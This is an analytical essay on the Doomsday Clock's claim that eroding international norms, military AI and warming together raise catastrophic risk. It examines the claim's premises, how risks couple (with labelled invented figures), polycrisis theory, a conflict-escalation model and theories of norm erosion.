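# Erosion of international norms and the combined risk from nuclear weapons, AI and climate change

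## The argument that weakening norms, AI and warming endanger the world together

Many scientists and officials argue that the weakening of international rules on weapons, the military adoption of artificial intelligence (AI) and global warming are together raising the chance of a global catastrophe. The best-known current version of the argument is published with the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic clock on which midnight stands for the end of civilisation by human hands. On 27 January 2026 the Clock's keepers moved it from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest since it first appeared in 1947, and it was still there in October.

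The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit media organisation in Chicago, publishes the Doomsday Clock. Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and University of Chicago scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs founded the Bulletin in 1945. Its editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, set the Clock himself until he died in 1973. A Science and Security Board of 18 experts now sets it, according to UChicago News' *The Doomsday Clock, explained*. The board's members work in fields ranging from nuclear science to military history, and its chair is Daniel Holz, a physicist at the University of Chicago. The board meets twice a year and consults a separate Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. The Clock at first covered only nuclear war. The Bulletin added climate change in 2007, and the board now also considers "disruptive technologies", including AI.

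The central claim of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) is that "hard-won global understandings are collapsing" because Russia, China, the United States and other major countries have become more aggressive and nationalistic. The Bulletin's board argues that this undermines the cooperation needed to address nuclear, climate, biological and AI risks.

The board cites three conflicts of 2025 as sources of nuclear risk: Russia's war in Ukraine, the fighting between India and Pakistan in May, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June. It also cites China's growing arsenal, an American plan for missile interceptors in space, and the approaching end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, which expired on 5 February 2026. A companion text, *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear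 slope* (2026), describes a year in which nuclear adversaries hardly discussed strategic stability and no country tried to stop a "breakdown of norms".

All three big powers are building AI into their defence sectors. The Bulletin's *Disruptive technologies* (2026) cites the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, as saying that a human will always make the final decision on nuclear use but that AI could conceivably enter the systems that advise on it. The board thinks heavy dependence on systems whose workings nobody can inspect would be dangerous even if a human makes the final decision. It also expects AI to spread false information and so damage the public debate needed to address every other danger. The board reports that carbon dioxide has reached 150 percent of its preindustrial level and that 2024 was the warmest year in a 175-year record. It complains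 that none of the last three UN climate summits emphasised phasing out fossil fuels.

The board then turns to the rise of nationalistic autocracy, including in countries with nuclear weapons. It calls autocracy a "threat accelerant", not an existential threat in itself. It argues that autocratic leaders cooperate less and answer to fewer people, which makes the other dangers harder to reverse. The board also claims that some dangers worsen others, but nearly all its examples involve AI. The main statement does not mention warming as a cause of war. The nuclear text makes only an indirect link, in which concern about the climate revives interest in nuclear power and more reactors make it harder to stop the spread of weapons.

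Earlier versions of the argument had other elements, and AI is the most recent addition. The Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time* shows the editors complaining in 1980 that states were acting more irrationally and that international institutions could not contain crises. In 2020 the board called online information warfare a "threat multiplier" that was compounding the dangers of nuclear war and climate change. In 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, it wrote of "eroding norms of international conduct" that underpin responses to many global risks.

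### What kind of number the Clock gives

The Clock's setting of 85 seconds is a judgement and does not represent a probability. Holz told the podcast host Liron Shapira (2026) that the board studies the evidence, discusses it and reaches a consensus, with "no math involved", and that the Clock "is not predictive". Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, said in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* in 2022 that the board asks whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than in earlier years. The physicist Lawrence Krauss, who chaired the Board of Sponsors in 2018, called the number "frankly arbitrary" in The New Republic's *What Even Is The Doomsday Clock?* and said that only the direction of change matters.

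When Shapira pressed Holz for his own estimate, he put the chance that civilisation ends within roughly a century, from any cause, at perhaps 30 to 40 percent and possibly as high as 50. He said he would be shocked if the true figure were below 20 percent. He stressed how uncertain the estimate is, and he did not derive it from the Clock.

Critics mostly object that nobody outside the board can check its work. Ball (2023), in *Let's call time on the Doomsday Clock*, asked where the formal methodology was and whether anyone had peer-reviewed it. The Clock has never stood further than 17 minutes from midnight, its setting in 1991, and Ball likened this to a risk scale of 1 to 100 that never drops below 99. Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again*, a 2016 blog post, adds that the Clock combines dangers with very different timescales. A nuclear war could be over in hours, while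 the Greenland ice sheet would take a century or more to melt. The post also reports that the Bulletin's editor, John Mecklin, declined to give specifics when asked how the board reaches its decision.

Mecklin replied that the setting is the best judgement of people who know these subjects in detail, not the output of an equation. The Bulletin compares itself to a doctor in its answers to common questions, which Middle East Transparent has reposted. The board looks at warhead numbers, carbon dioxide levels and sea-level rise the way a doctor looks at lab tests, then makes a diagnosis. The comparison is a little generous, because doctors learn from patients whose illness has run its course and, as Holz concedes, there is no such record for the end of a civilisation.

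The Doomsday Clock stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, although President Kennedy at one stage put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. The following year the Bulletin moved it back to twelve minutes. In *Remembering the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012), the Bulletin's staff explain that the Clock follows trends and the capacity of leaders to respond. The crisis lasted only weeks, and afterwards the two governments installed a hotline and signed a treaty ending their nuclear tests in the atmosphere. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the Clock will miss a short crisis, however dangerous.

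Other critics think politics influences how the clock is set. The sociologist Anne Hendershott argues in The American Spectator's *The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science* (2026) that the board should have moved the hands back because, according to American intelligence assessments, the strikes on Iran had delayed its nuclear programme by up to two years. The board thought it was unclear whether the strikes had constrained Iran or persuaded it to seek a bomb in secret. Both effects are possible, and the complaint about method is strong here because the Bulletin publishes no rule for weighing one against the other.

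Much of the case for the Doomsday Clock is that it attracts publicity. In 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026), Alexandra Bell, who now heads the Bulletin, asked whether a plain statement by scientists would reach as many people. It probably would not, but reach is not evidence of accuracy. The Clock is best treated as testimony that informed people believe the danger has grown. Whether they are right depends on the steps of the argument, which need their own evidence.

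### The terms

An **international norm** is a shared standard of what states should or should not do, whether or not a treaty records it. A **treaty** is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, for example, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them, while the nuclear powers promise help with civilian nuclear energy and, eventually, disarmament. India and Pakistan never joined, so the treaty does not bind them. Yet their nuclear tests in 1998 caused outrage around the world, which makes sense only if other governments thought the standard applied to them anyway. The outrage also shows why a single violation differs from **norm erosion**, a lasting loss of a norm's acceptance or observance. The board's phrase "global understandings" is looser and seems to cover treaties, norms and habits of consultation.

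**Deterrence** means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable retaliation. It can work between states that share no norms. In the Bulletin's 2012 collection, Roald Sagdeev, a Soviet space scientist, recalled a dinner with Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis. McNamara put the American advantage in nuclear forces at about 17 to 1, but he still found a first strike a sobering prospect because a single missile might survive in the Russian forests and its commander would fire it.

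**Escalation** is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. India and Pakistan fought for 88 hours in May 2025 before a ceasefire. According to the Bulletin, they crossed earlier red lines by using drones and missiles.

**Nuclear command and control** consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and give the order. It can fail even when nobody wants a war. In 1995 the Russian military mistook an American-Norwegian research rocket for a nuclear missile, and President Boris Yeltsin had to decide whether to attack the United States.

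A **global catastrophe** is an event that kills a large share of humanity. One common threshold is 10 percent, which today would mean more than 800 million people. Holz describes midnight on the Clock as a world in which people may survive but electricity and functioning governments are gone. An event could meet one of these definitions without meeting the other, so estimates that use different definitions are not directly comparable.

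### The argument in six premises

The board does not set out its case step by step. Put in order, the wider argument runs as follows:

1. International norms have restrained the use and the spread of weapons.
2. Those norms are eroding.
3. AI adds danger where norms are weak.
4. Warming adds danger too.
5. These effects compound, so that the combined risk is greater than the separate risks would suggest.
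6. Governments must therefore address the threats together.

The board largely takes premise (1) for granted, but there are other serious explanations for why the nuclear powers did not use their weapons. Fear of retaliation may have restrained them, or they may have been lucky. McNamara said long after the Cuban crisis that Khrushchev and Kennedy "were lucky as well as wise". The loss of norms matters less than the board believes if deterrence was the main reason, and if it was luck, the world was never as safe as its norms made it look.

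Premise (2) is a historical claim that is easy to overstate. Counting expired treaties will not show whether it is true, because states can go on respecting a treaty's limits after it lapses, and a norm can weaken while the treaty that records it is still in force.

The words "where norms are weak" are important to premise (3). A faulty AI system in nuclear command and control would be dangerous however well states behaved towards one another, but weak norms might add to the danger by making states act in haste. Holz told Shapira that in a winner-takes-all race any talk of AI safety or regulation looks like losing, and that this context is what makes the prospect terrifying. On that account, the absence of agreed limits speeds up the race.

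Premise (4) depends more on how warming could lead to catastrophe than on how hot it gets. Holz accepts that over the coming decades heat and storms will probably kill far fewer people directly than a nuclear war would. He worries that warming could ruin farmland and water supplies, forcing tens or hundreds of millions of people to move, and that states could then become unstable and fight a war that draws in nuclear weapons. Each step needs evidence, and the whole sequence is less likely than its least likely step.

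Holz puts most weight on premise (5). He asks his listeners to compare a world with climate change to the same world without it, and holds that in the first "all these other risks go up significantly". In February 2026 he was trying to write a "doomsday equation" to replace the board's informal discussion. He said the risks gave reasonable-sounding numbers when taken one at a time, but even very mild couplings between them changed the result radically. How far that is true depends on details of the calculation that a verbal statement can leave vague, such as which risks influence which, and by how much.

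Premise (6) does not follow from premise (5). If warming makes nuclear war more likely, a treaty that cuts arsenals also reduces the harm that warming can do, and governments can sign it without agreeing on anything about carbon dioxide. Compounding may even make action on a single threat more valuable. To reach (6), the argument needs the further premise that no one can usefully reduce one of these threats while the others remain. A threat has the opposite property, **separability**, if states can usefully reduce it whatever happens to the others.

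The board is inconsistent on this point. It blames one failure of leadership for all the dangers and wants cooperation to replace competition in every area, which is close to (6), but its practical requests are mostly separate. The Bulletin asks the United States and Russia to resume talks on their arsenals, Congress to support renewable energy, and the three big powers to discuss guidelines for AI in their militaries, especially in nuclear command and control. None of these requests depends on another being met first.

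## How separate dangers can combine

According to premise (5), weak norms, AI and warming compound, and Holz thinks that even mild couplings between risks radically change the result. Whether they do depends on the kind of coupling, since "compound" can mean several different relations, some of which barely change the total risk.

Two dangers are **independent** if the probability of one is the same whether or not the other occurs. An asteroid impact and a nuclear war are nearly independent. Dangers have a **common cause** if one condition raises the probability of both. Weak norms, for example, might make both nuclear use and the reckless deployment of military AI more likely. Sometimes **one danger causes another**, such as when a drought starts a war.

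Distrust between two governments may make a false alarm slightly more likely to lead to war, and so may software that leaves their leaders less time to decide. These two factors **interact** if together they raise the risk of war by more than the sum of their separate effects.

In **compound damage**, two disasters do more harm at the same time than they would have done ten years apart, even if neither makes the other more likely. For example, a country that has just lost its harvest cannot send grain to a neighbour recovering from a war.

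### An example with invented figures

Suppose, using invented figures, that three dangers have probabilities of 4, 3 and 2 percent over a fixed period. If they are independent, the chance of escaping all three is 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.98, or about 91.26 percent, so the chance of at least one is about 8.74 percent. Adding the three probabilities gives 9 percent, which is slightly too high because it counts futures with more than one disaster more than once.

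Now suppose all three dangers depend on international norms, which are equally likely to hold or fail. Each danger is half as likely as before if the norms hold, and one and a half times as likely if they fail.

| Chance of | Independent dangers | If norms hold | If norms fail | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least one disaster | 8.74% | 4.4% | 12.9% | 8.68% |
| two or more | 0.26% | 0.06% | 0.57% | 0.32% |
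| all three | 0.0024% | 0.0003% | 0.0081% | 0.0042% |

When the dangers depend on the same norms, the total chance of at least one disaster falls slightly, because the average number of disasters stays the same but more of them occur together. The chance of two or more rises by about a quarter. Norms still matter a great deal to anyone who can influence them, since the chance of at least one disaster is nearly three times as high if norms fail as it is if they hold.

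Because the multipliers 0.5 and 1.5 average out to 1, using them assumes that the original estimates already allowed for the possibility that norms might fail. If the estimates instead assumed healthy norms, each danger would be multiplied by 1.5 if norms failed and stay the same if they held. The total would then rise to 10.8 percent. This increase comes from correcting three estimates that were too low, and it would occur even if the dangers were unrelated. Anyone who raises a risk estimate to account for norm erosion therefore needs to know what the separate estimates already include. For example, an expert who estimated the risk of nuclear war in 2026 presumably already took the end of New START into account.

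When two disasters share a cause, one can also seem to cause the other. In the example, if the first disaster happens, the probability that norms have failed rises from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of the second disaster rises from 3 to 3.75 percent. The first disaster is only evidence that norms have failed, and does nothing to bring about the second. The philosopher Toby Ord draws a similar distinction in an update to *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to humanity's future. He writes that efforts to cut emissions actually lowered the risk from climate change, whereas new evidence that temperatures respond less to emissions than scientists had feared showed that the risk had been lower all along.

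Suppose next that there is no common cause, but that the first disaster, if it happens, raises the chance of the second from 3 to 30 percent. The chance of at least one disaster stays at 8.74 percent, because the increase applies only after a disaster has already happened. The chance of two or more rises from 0.26 to 1.31 percent.

This changes if the trigger is not itself a catastrophe. Warming is already under way, and it could make a war more likely without killing a tenth of humanity. If it raises the first danger from 4 to 5 percent, the total rises from 8.74 to 9.69 percent, or almost one percentage point. The board's argument depends on links of this sort, between existing conditions and future disasters. If one global catastrophe led to another, the outcome would be worse, but the chance of at least one occurring would hardly change.

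The bottom rows of the table can matter most when the damage from separate disasters adds up. If each disaster killed 6 percent of humanity, one alone would not pass the commonly used 10 percent threshold for a global catastrophe, but any two together would. The chance of a global catastrophe would then be the chance of two or more disasters. The common cause would raise that chance by a quarter and the trigger would raise it fivefold, even though neither changes the chance of a single disaster much.

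### Interaction depends on the scale

Whether two factors interact depends on how one expects their separate effects to combine. Suppose that either of two factors, acting alone, raises a 4 percent risk to 5 percent (again an invented figure). Someone who adds the effects expects 6 percent when both are present. Someone who multiplies them expects 6.25 percent (4 × 1.25 × 1.25), because each factor raises the risk by a quarter. If the true figure is 6.1 percent, the first person finds an interaction, while the second finds that the factors do slightly less together than expected. Neither is mistaken, but the combined effect exceeds both expectations only if the risk is above 6.25 percent.

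The gap here is only a quarter of a point, but it widens quickly as factors get stronger or more numerous. If four factors each double a risk of 1 percent, adding their effects gives 5 percent and multiplying them gives 16 percent. A calculation like Holz's "doomsday equation" could therefore give radical results mainly because its designer chose to multiply. That choice may be right, but it needs a reason. The phrase "threat multiplier" does not supply one, because it usually means only that warming makes existing causes of conflict worse.

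Observation will not settle whether separate dangers interact to change the risk of nuclear war. Researchers would need tens of thousands of comparable cases to distinguish a 6 percent risk from a 6.25 percent risk by counting outcomes, and no two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war. Claims about interaction at this level have to rest on a mechanism, for which smaller events may provide evidence.

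Interactions between dangers can also reduce risk. The Cuban missile crisis led to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, and a similar shock may make the next confrontation safer. If a model includes only reinforcing links, its result that the dangers reinforce each other follows from that assumption.

### Risk factors and systemic risk

Ord also gave the name "risk factor" to conditions that make other dangers worse. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction, permanent collapse and inescapable tyranny. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) explains that a risk factor is a situation or event that may not be an existential risk itself but that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens the ability to respond to one. The usual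 example is a war between great powers. Humanity would probably survive such a war, but the fighting could push governments to use weapons of mass destruction or to develop worse ones.

Health researchers measure the harm from smoking by asking how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked. Ord proposed measuring great-power war's contribution to existential risk the same way, by asking how much of that risk would disappear without such war. His rough guess was as much as a tenth of the total for this century. Holz similarly compares a world with climate change to the same world without it.

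The shares of risk due to different factors cannot be added up. In the example of the two factors that multiply, removing either one lowers the risk from 6.25 to 5 percent, a cut of 20 percent. Removing both lowers it to 4 percent, which is a cut of 36 percent, less than the 40 percent that adding the two cuts would give. This is because part of the risk needs both factors, so it is counted in each factor's share. If one analyst calculates how much risk comes from norm erosion and another how much comes from AI, both may count some of the same risk.

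Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argued in 2022 that AI was already a possible risk factor, even without a machine as generally capable as a human. They thought a sense of racing against rival states could discourage international cooperation, tempt developers to neglect safety and raise the chance of armed conflict. None of these mechanisms depends on AI being as limited as it was in 2022. But they offered these links as hypotheses and deliberately said little about how AI might help humanity respond to other dangers, so their paper cannot show whether AI increases risk on balance.

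Ord's term describes a condition's effect on total risk, but not how that effect comes about. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) try to explain this in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, which treats the world's economies, governments and infrastructure as one connected system. They define a hazard as an event or process that could directly cause harm, such as a volcanic eruption or the use of nuclear weapons. The system's vulnerability determines how large a catastrophe follows from a given hazard. Amplification is the process by which a hazard does far more harm than its direct impact. For instance, when the container ship *Ever Given* ran aground in the Suez Canal in March 2021, it cost billions of dollars in lost trade.

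Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that vulnerability is rising, mostly as a by-product of success. Trade and travel connect more places, food production relies on fewer crops and suppliers, and most people now depend on technology that no single person understands. They borrow a thought experiment about a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying them all together prevents many small accidents because each ladder is much less likely to fall, which is why people keep doing it, but if one does fall, they all fall. Like the common cause in the table, the rope makes accidents happen at the same time.

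The framework also includes latent risk, which stays dormant until conditions change. If governments cooled the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere and then suddenly stopped, the suppressed warming would return very quickly. That danger would exist from the day the spraying began, but nobody would notice it while the spraying continued.

"Amplification" in this framework covers both a hazard that triggers another hazard and hazards that do more damage because they coincide. As the invented figures showed, the two can have quite different effects on the chance of catastrophe. Arnscheidt and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb they call "non-absolute", that humanity faces global catastrophic "risk – not risks". The rule is a useful warning against studying each hazard in isolation, but it does not mean that they are all a single hazard.

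They also acknowledge that the framework is not a complete causal model and gives no probabilities. It does not deal well with hazards that trigger one another or build up slowly, which is a problem for an argument about warming. Describing the dangers as a single system can also hide who is responsible for them. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and 78 companies and state producers of fossil fuels account for more than 70 percent of all carbon dioxide emissions to date.

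*Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), written for the UN's disaster-risk office, starts from a catalogue of 302 hazards and identifies ten that could escalate to a global catastrophe. It draws on a literature review, consultations and 254 responses to an expert survey. The ten include international armed conflict, nuclear weapons and the nuclear winter that might follow their use. The paper places climate change and AI outside the list, as processes that could create, modify or amplify other hazards.

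That division of roles fits the wider argument well, with war as the event and warming and AI as the conditions that make it more likely or more harmful. But the evidence behind it is expert opinion about what could happen, and the survey did not measure the strength of any of the links. The catalogue also seems to have had no entries for AI hazards, which may partly explain why AI was put in its own category.

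### Polycrisis

The popular word for this is "polycrisis". Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern used it in the 1990s, and it became fashionable at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2023. Most people who use it mean that many things are going wrong at once. Michael Lawrence, Thomas Homer-Dixon and their co-authors have tried to turn it into a causal theory. They define a global polycrisis as crises in several global systems that are causally entangled in ways that significantly worsen humanity's prospects. The combined harm must differ from the sum of the harms the crises would have caused separately, and it will usually be greater. In the terms used above, this is normally a claim about interaction on the additive scale, applied to harm.

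In their model, a stress builds up slowly and makes a system easier to upset. A trigger is a sudden event that pushes the weakened system out of its usual range, and a crisis is the harmful instability that follows. In the 2008 financial crisis, the stresses were overvalued housing and the tangled debts of large banks, and the trigger was the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers. Several systems can share a stress or a trigger, as when Russia's invasion of Ukraine upset both energy and food supplies. A crisis in one system can also add to the stresses in another, and if the effects run both ways, they form a feedback loop.

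Lawrence and his co-authors propose several loops, one of which bears directly on norms. In it, economic turmoil helps nationalist leaders into power, these leaders cooperate less with other countries, and less cooperation weakens action on climate change. Extreme weather then drives people to migrate, and the reaction to migrants strengthens the nationalists. This is close to what the Bulletin's board says about autocracy, but it spells out the steps. Each step is plausible, and research exists on several of them, but it is uncertain whether the whole loop operates, and how fast. The researchers concede that it is unclear exactly how today's crises connect.

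The most common objection to the term "polycrisis" is that it merely relabels simultaneous troubles. At Davos the historian Niall Ferguson dismissed the supposed polycrisis as "just history happening". The political scientist Daniel Drezner, in *So you're worried about a polycrisis*, is a little more sympathetic. He thinks the term's proponents are getting at something real when they say that a more connected world is open to connected failures. The Cascade Institute's *Earth’s polycrisis is no mere illusion* answers Ferguson by explaining how two such troubles are linked. Outbreaks of diseases that jump from animals to humans have become worse and more frequent since HIV appeared. Warming makes such outbreaks more likely, so extreme weather and pandemics will increasingly strike at the same time.

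This is the right kind of answer because it names a cause that somebody can check. However, an increase in coincidences between weather disasters and pandemics does not show that the two are linked. If each becomes twice as frequent for unrelated reasons, they will coincide four times as often by chance alone. The evidence has to come from the mechanism itself, here from research on how warming brings people and animals into new contact. A link between warming and disease is also not evidence about nuclear weapons or AI.

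*The mirage of polycrisis* (Cant, 2025) makes a different criticism, from the left. Through a reading of the historian Adam Tooze, who did much to popularise the word "polycrisis", it argues that the concept replaces structural explanation with a mass of data and implies a politics of stabilising existing economic relations. The point about method is fair even if one does not share Cant's Marxist framework. A diagram with arrows between every pair of crises can hide a common cause outside it, such as the failure of leadership that the Bulletin's board blames.

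It is reasonable to keep the theory's vocabulary of stresses, triggers and feedbacks, because people who use it have to state the link they have in mind. The theory's definition goes further, since Lawrence and his co-authors infer from the crises' entanglement that nobody can resolve them individually. That inference needs the same extra premise about separability as the step from (5) to (6).

### A model of how smaller wars spread

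In August 2026 three researchers tried to write some of these links down as formulas. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, study civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that are not fought between great powers. They ask whether such conflicts add much to the risk of catastrophe as AI spreads. Their first model follows a conflict step by step:

risk of great-power war = rate of smaller conflicts × chance that great powers join on opposing sides × chance that this escalates towards direct fighting × (1 − chance that they de-escalate)

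Their second model covers general relations between great powers. They multiply the normal rate of great-power crises by the chance that a crisis becomes a war and by an "instability effect", which equals 1 if smaller wars don't affect those relations and more than 1 if they worsen them. For terrorism, they multiply the rate of attempts, the chance of success and the severity of an attack. They give no formula for loss of control over AI because they think the mechanisms are too speculative and the numbers would give false precision.

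The step-by-step formula shows how Holz could be right about mild couplings, because small changes at several steps can multiply into a large change in the overall risk. Suppose the share of dangerous confrontations that great powers defuse falls from 95 percent to 90 percent. The share they fail to defuse then doubles. If weaker norms also raise the chances of involvement and of escalation by a fifth each, the risk of war almost triples. These figures are invented, but the multiplication is sound for a chain in which each step can only follow the one before.

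Whether they do depends on the inputs, and the evidence for these is limited. Kempkey and colleagues rate each change in words, on a scale that British intelligence analysts use for probabilities. They stress that a rating such as "highly likely" refers to the direction of a change, not its size. They think proxy conflicts are somewhat likely to raise the risk of great-power war, by an amount that may be small. One of the few measured figures comes from a study of 58 cases in which great powers had committed themselves to defending allies. In 41.4 percent of them, the commitment failed to stop the adversary from escalating. This figure is useful background, but it can't be put directly into the formula because failures to protect an ally are much more common than direct wars between great powers.

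The factors may also offset one another. States often use proxies so they can deny involvement and avoid a direct clash, so more involvement might come with less escalation. Multiplying worldwide averages would miss this. Kempkey and colleagues recommend assessing particular pairs of countries instead, since about 5 percent of pairs account for a disproportionate share of wars.

The hardest fact for their argument to explain is that dozens of Cold War proxy conflicts led to no direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They reply that the danger was high but that the two sides managed it, sometimes barely. American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week, and people had time to check each one. They worry that AI will shorten that time and fill crises with false information. Their reading of the Cold War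 is reasonable, but the record also fits other explanations. A product close to zero shows that at least one factor was very small, but not which one. Perhaps leaders were good at stepping back, or perhaps the confrontations were less likely to escalate than they looked.

Kempkey and colleagues then look for variables that appear in both of their models of great-power war. They find five:

- the quality of the information available to governments
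- the time leaders have to decide
- how threatened great powers feel
- the spread of military capabilities
- norm erosion

They argue that weaker norms of sovereignty make it easier for a great power to join someone else's war, and that weaker norms on the use of force make escalation more likely. In the second model, norm erosion makes a crisis more likely to begin. This makes it a possible common cause, like the norms in the table. But how often a variable appears in a diagram doesn't show how strong its effect is, so norm erosion could appear everywhere and still matter little. Warming is not among the five.

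Kempkey and colleagues use multiplication in all their formulas, but they do not model interactions between the pathways. They note that this omission could bias the result in either direction. Treating the pathways separately understates the total risk if they reinforce one another, but it may count the same risk more than once if several pathways share a driver, such as the spread of AI. They flag the shared drivers but do not try to determine which error is larger. The paper therefore gives good reasons to look for compounding but no estimate of it, and premise (5) requires at least a rough estimate.

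They also treat norm erosion as a consequence of war. They argue that smaller wars set precedents that weaken the restraints on great powers, for example when armies use autonomous weapons where no agreed rule limits them. If wars weaken norms and weak norms lead to more wars, the two form a feedback loop, which a formula that calculates each effect once, in one direction, won't capture. To estimate the loop's strength, researchers would first need a way to measure norm erosion other than by counting wars.

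## What counts as erosion, and which weapons norms have eroded

Political scientists judge whether a norm is eroding by what governments do, what reasons they give and how other governments react. By these measures, premise (2) is partly true. The United States and Russia have largely stopped limiting their nuclear arsenals by agreement, and several European states have left the treaty banning landmines. The norms against nuclear testing and against new nuclear-armed states are under strain but still hold.

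### How norms gain and lose force

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink published their model of a norm's "life cycle" in 1998. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann count it among the most influential models in the field in *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2013). In their model, Finnemore and Sikkink describe how campaigners first persuade a few governments that some conduct is wrong. Once enough governments agree, often about a third of them, others follow quickly, partly because they want to look respectable. Eventually governments take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

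The campaign against anti-personnel landmines moved through the early part of this cycle very quickly. By May 1997, about 60 states, roughly a third of the total, supported a ban. Britain and France, which both produced mines, began supporting it in the middle of that year, and more than 120 states signed the treaty in Ottawa in December. The United States did not sign, but it kept explaining why it needed mines in Korea, which it would have had no reason to do if it saw no norm against them.

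The life cycle has no stage for decline. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann think this is because early researchers were anxious to prove that norms mattered at all, and so treated any dispute over an established norm as a sign of weakness. Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn later argued that erosion starts when states break a norm and nobody punishes them. Their 2016 paper, *Norm challenges and norm death*, uses six case studies to illustrate the conditions under which challenges succeed. Success is more likely if the challengers are stronger than the norm's defenders. In that case, governments can reinterpret a vague norm so that it covers less, but they can't do this with a precise norm, and they abandon it if circumstances are also changing.

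Deitelhoff and Zimmermann add a distinction between two kinds of dispute. When governments dispute a norm's **application**, they accept the norm but argue about whether it covers a particular case or what it requires there. When they dispute its **validity**, they argue about whether anyone should have to follow it. Disputes over application are normal, because nobody can foresee every situation when drafting a rule, and such disputes often make the rule clearer. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's example is the "responsibility to protect", the principle that other states should act when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. In the case of the ban on commercial whaling, governments first argued over how to apply it and later over whether it was justified at all, which weakened the ban.

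Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (*International Norm Disputes*, 2023) found the same pattern in recent and historical cases, except that a dispute over application can also damage a norm if it becomes permanent. In the recent cases, governments began to dispute a norm's validity when they thought international institutions were treating them unfairly. In the historical cases, the challengers' power mattered more.

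Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, think that researchers have been too quick to declare norms dead. They re-examined four norms that others had described as dead or dying: those against mercenaries, torture and unrestricted submarine warfare, and the one requiring a formal declaration of war. They argue that each had changed, become obsolete or been replaced by another norm. They also object to using compliance as the main measure of a norm's strength, because norms belong to larger structures of rules that help them survive even when many states break them.

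That is a good argument against declaring norms dead, but premise (2) is a much weaker claim. A norm can lose much of its influence on governments without disappearing, and a modified norm may permit the same conduct that originally worried people. For example, if governments define torture narrowly enough, they can keep the norm against it and still treat prisoners just as badly.

### A test for erosion

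Four kinds of evidence bear on whether a norm is eroding:

- **observance:** how many of the states that could break the norm do so, and how often
- **justification:** whether violators deny the act, claim an exception or reject the norm
- **reaction:** whether other governments call the act a violation and make it costly
- **institutional support:** whether treaties, inspectors and international bodies still uphold the norm

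Nobody can directly observe how far governments accept a norm, so it has to be inferred from justification and reaction. Institutional support mainly helps show whether a loss will last, because a working treaty gives the norm's defenders something to return to after a setback. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) reports that scholars already use similar measures, often in combination. Scholars have often reached competing conclusions about the same norm, which is a reason not to rely on any one measure.

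A violation can leave a norm intact if the violator denies it or others condemn it. A government that denies using a banned weapon concedes that using it would be wrong, which gives critics a standard to hold it to. Governments that condemn the act publicly confirm that the rule applied. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann suggest, for example, that American violations of the torture ban might even strengthen the ban if the United States claimed a valid exemption or other states condemned its conduct. On their account, a norm is stable as long as compliance is fairly high and states still describe violations as violations.

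However, a government that denies breaking a norm for years without facing consequences shows others that they can probably break it too, and Deitelhoff and Zimmermann accept that constant non-compliance eventually destroys a norm. Claiming an exception can be just as damaging. A claim of self-defence is formally an argument about how the norm applies, but if every state that wants a weapon can make that claim, little of the norm is left.

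### New START and the norm of agreed limits

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. When it expired in February 2026, the world's two largest arsenals had no agreed limits for the first time since 1972, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026).

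Woolf (2026), in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, distinguishes formal treaties from the informal norms that set the boundaries of nuclear competition. During the 1950s and 1960s, memories of Hiroshima and the fallout from atmospheric tests persuaded many leaders that nuclear weapons were different from other weapons and that only the most extreme circumstances could justify their use. These norms preceded the treaty limits, since Washington and Moscow did not limit their missile launchers until the 1970s and agreed to cut deployed warheads only later. Woolf therefore thinks norms could do more to manage the competition now that the treaties have gone. She suggests the nuclear powers start by reissuing earlier statements about the dangers of an unrestrained contest.

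But treaties also helped to create some of those norms. In *The Great Unraveling*, Tannenwald (2018) gives the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as an example. The treaty restricted defences against missiles. A state would agree to stay undefended only if it expected that its rival did not intend to strike first, so the treaty also recorded a shared understanding that nuclear weapons were for deterrence and not for fighting wars. Tannenwald thinks deterrence might have worked without such agreements but would not have been stable. When the United States left the treaty in 2002, nothing replaced that understanding. In 2018, while New START was still in force, she described arms control as one of the norms "disappearing altogether".

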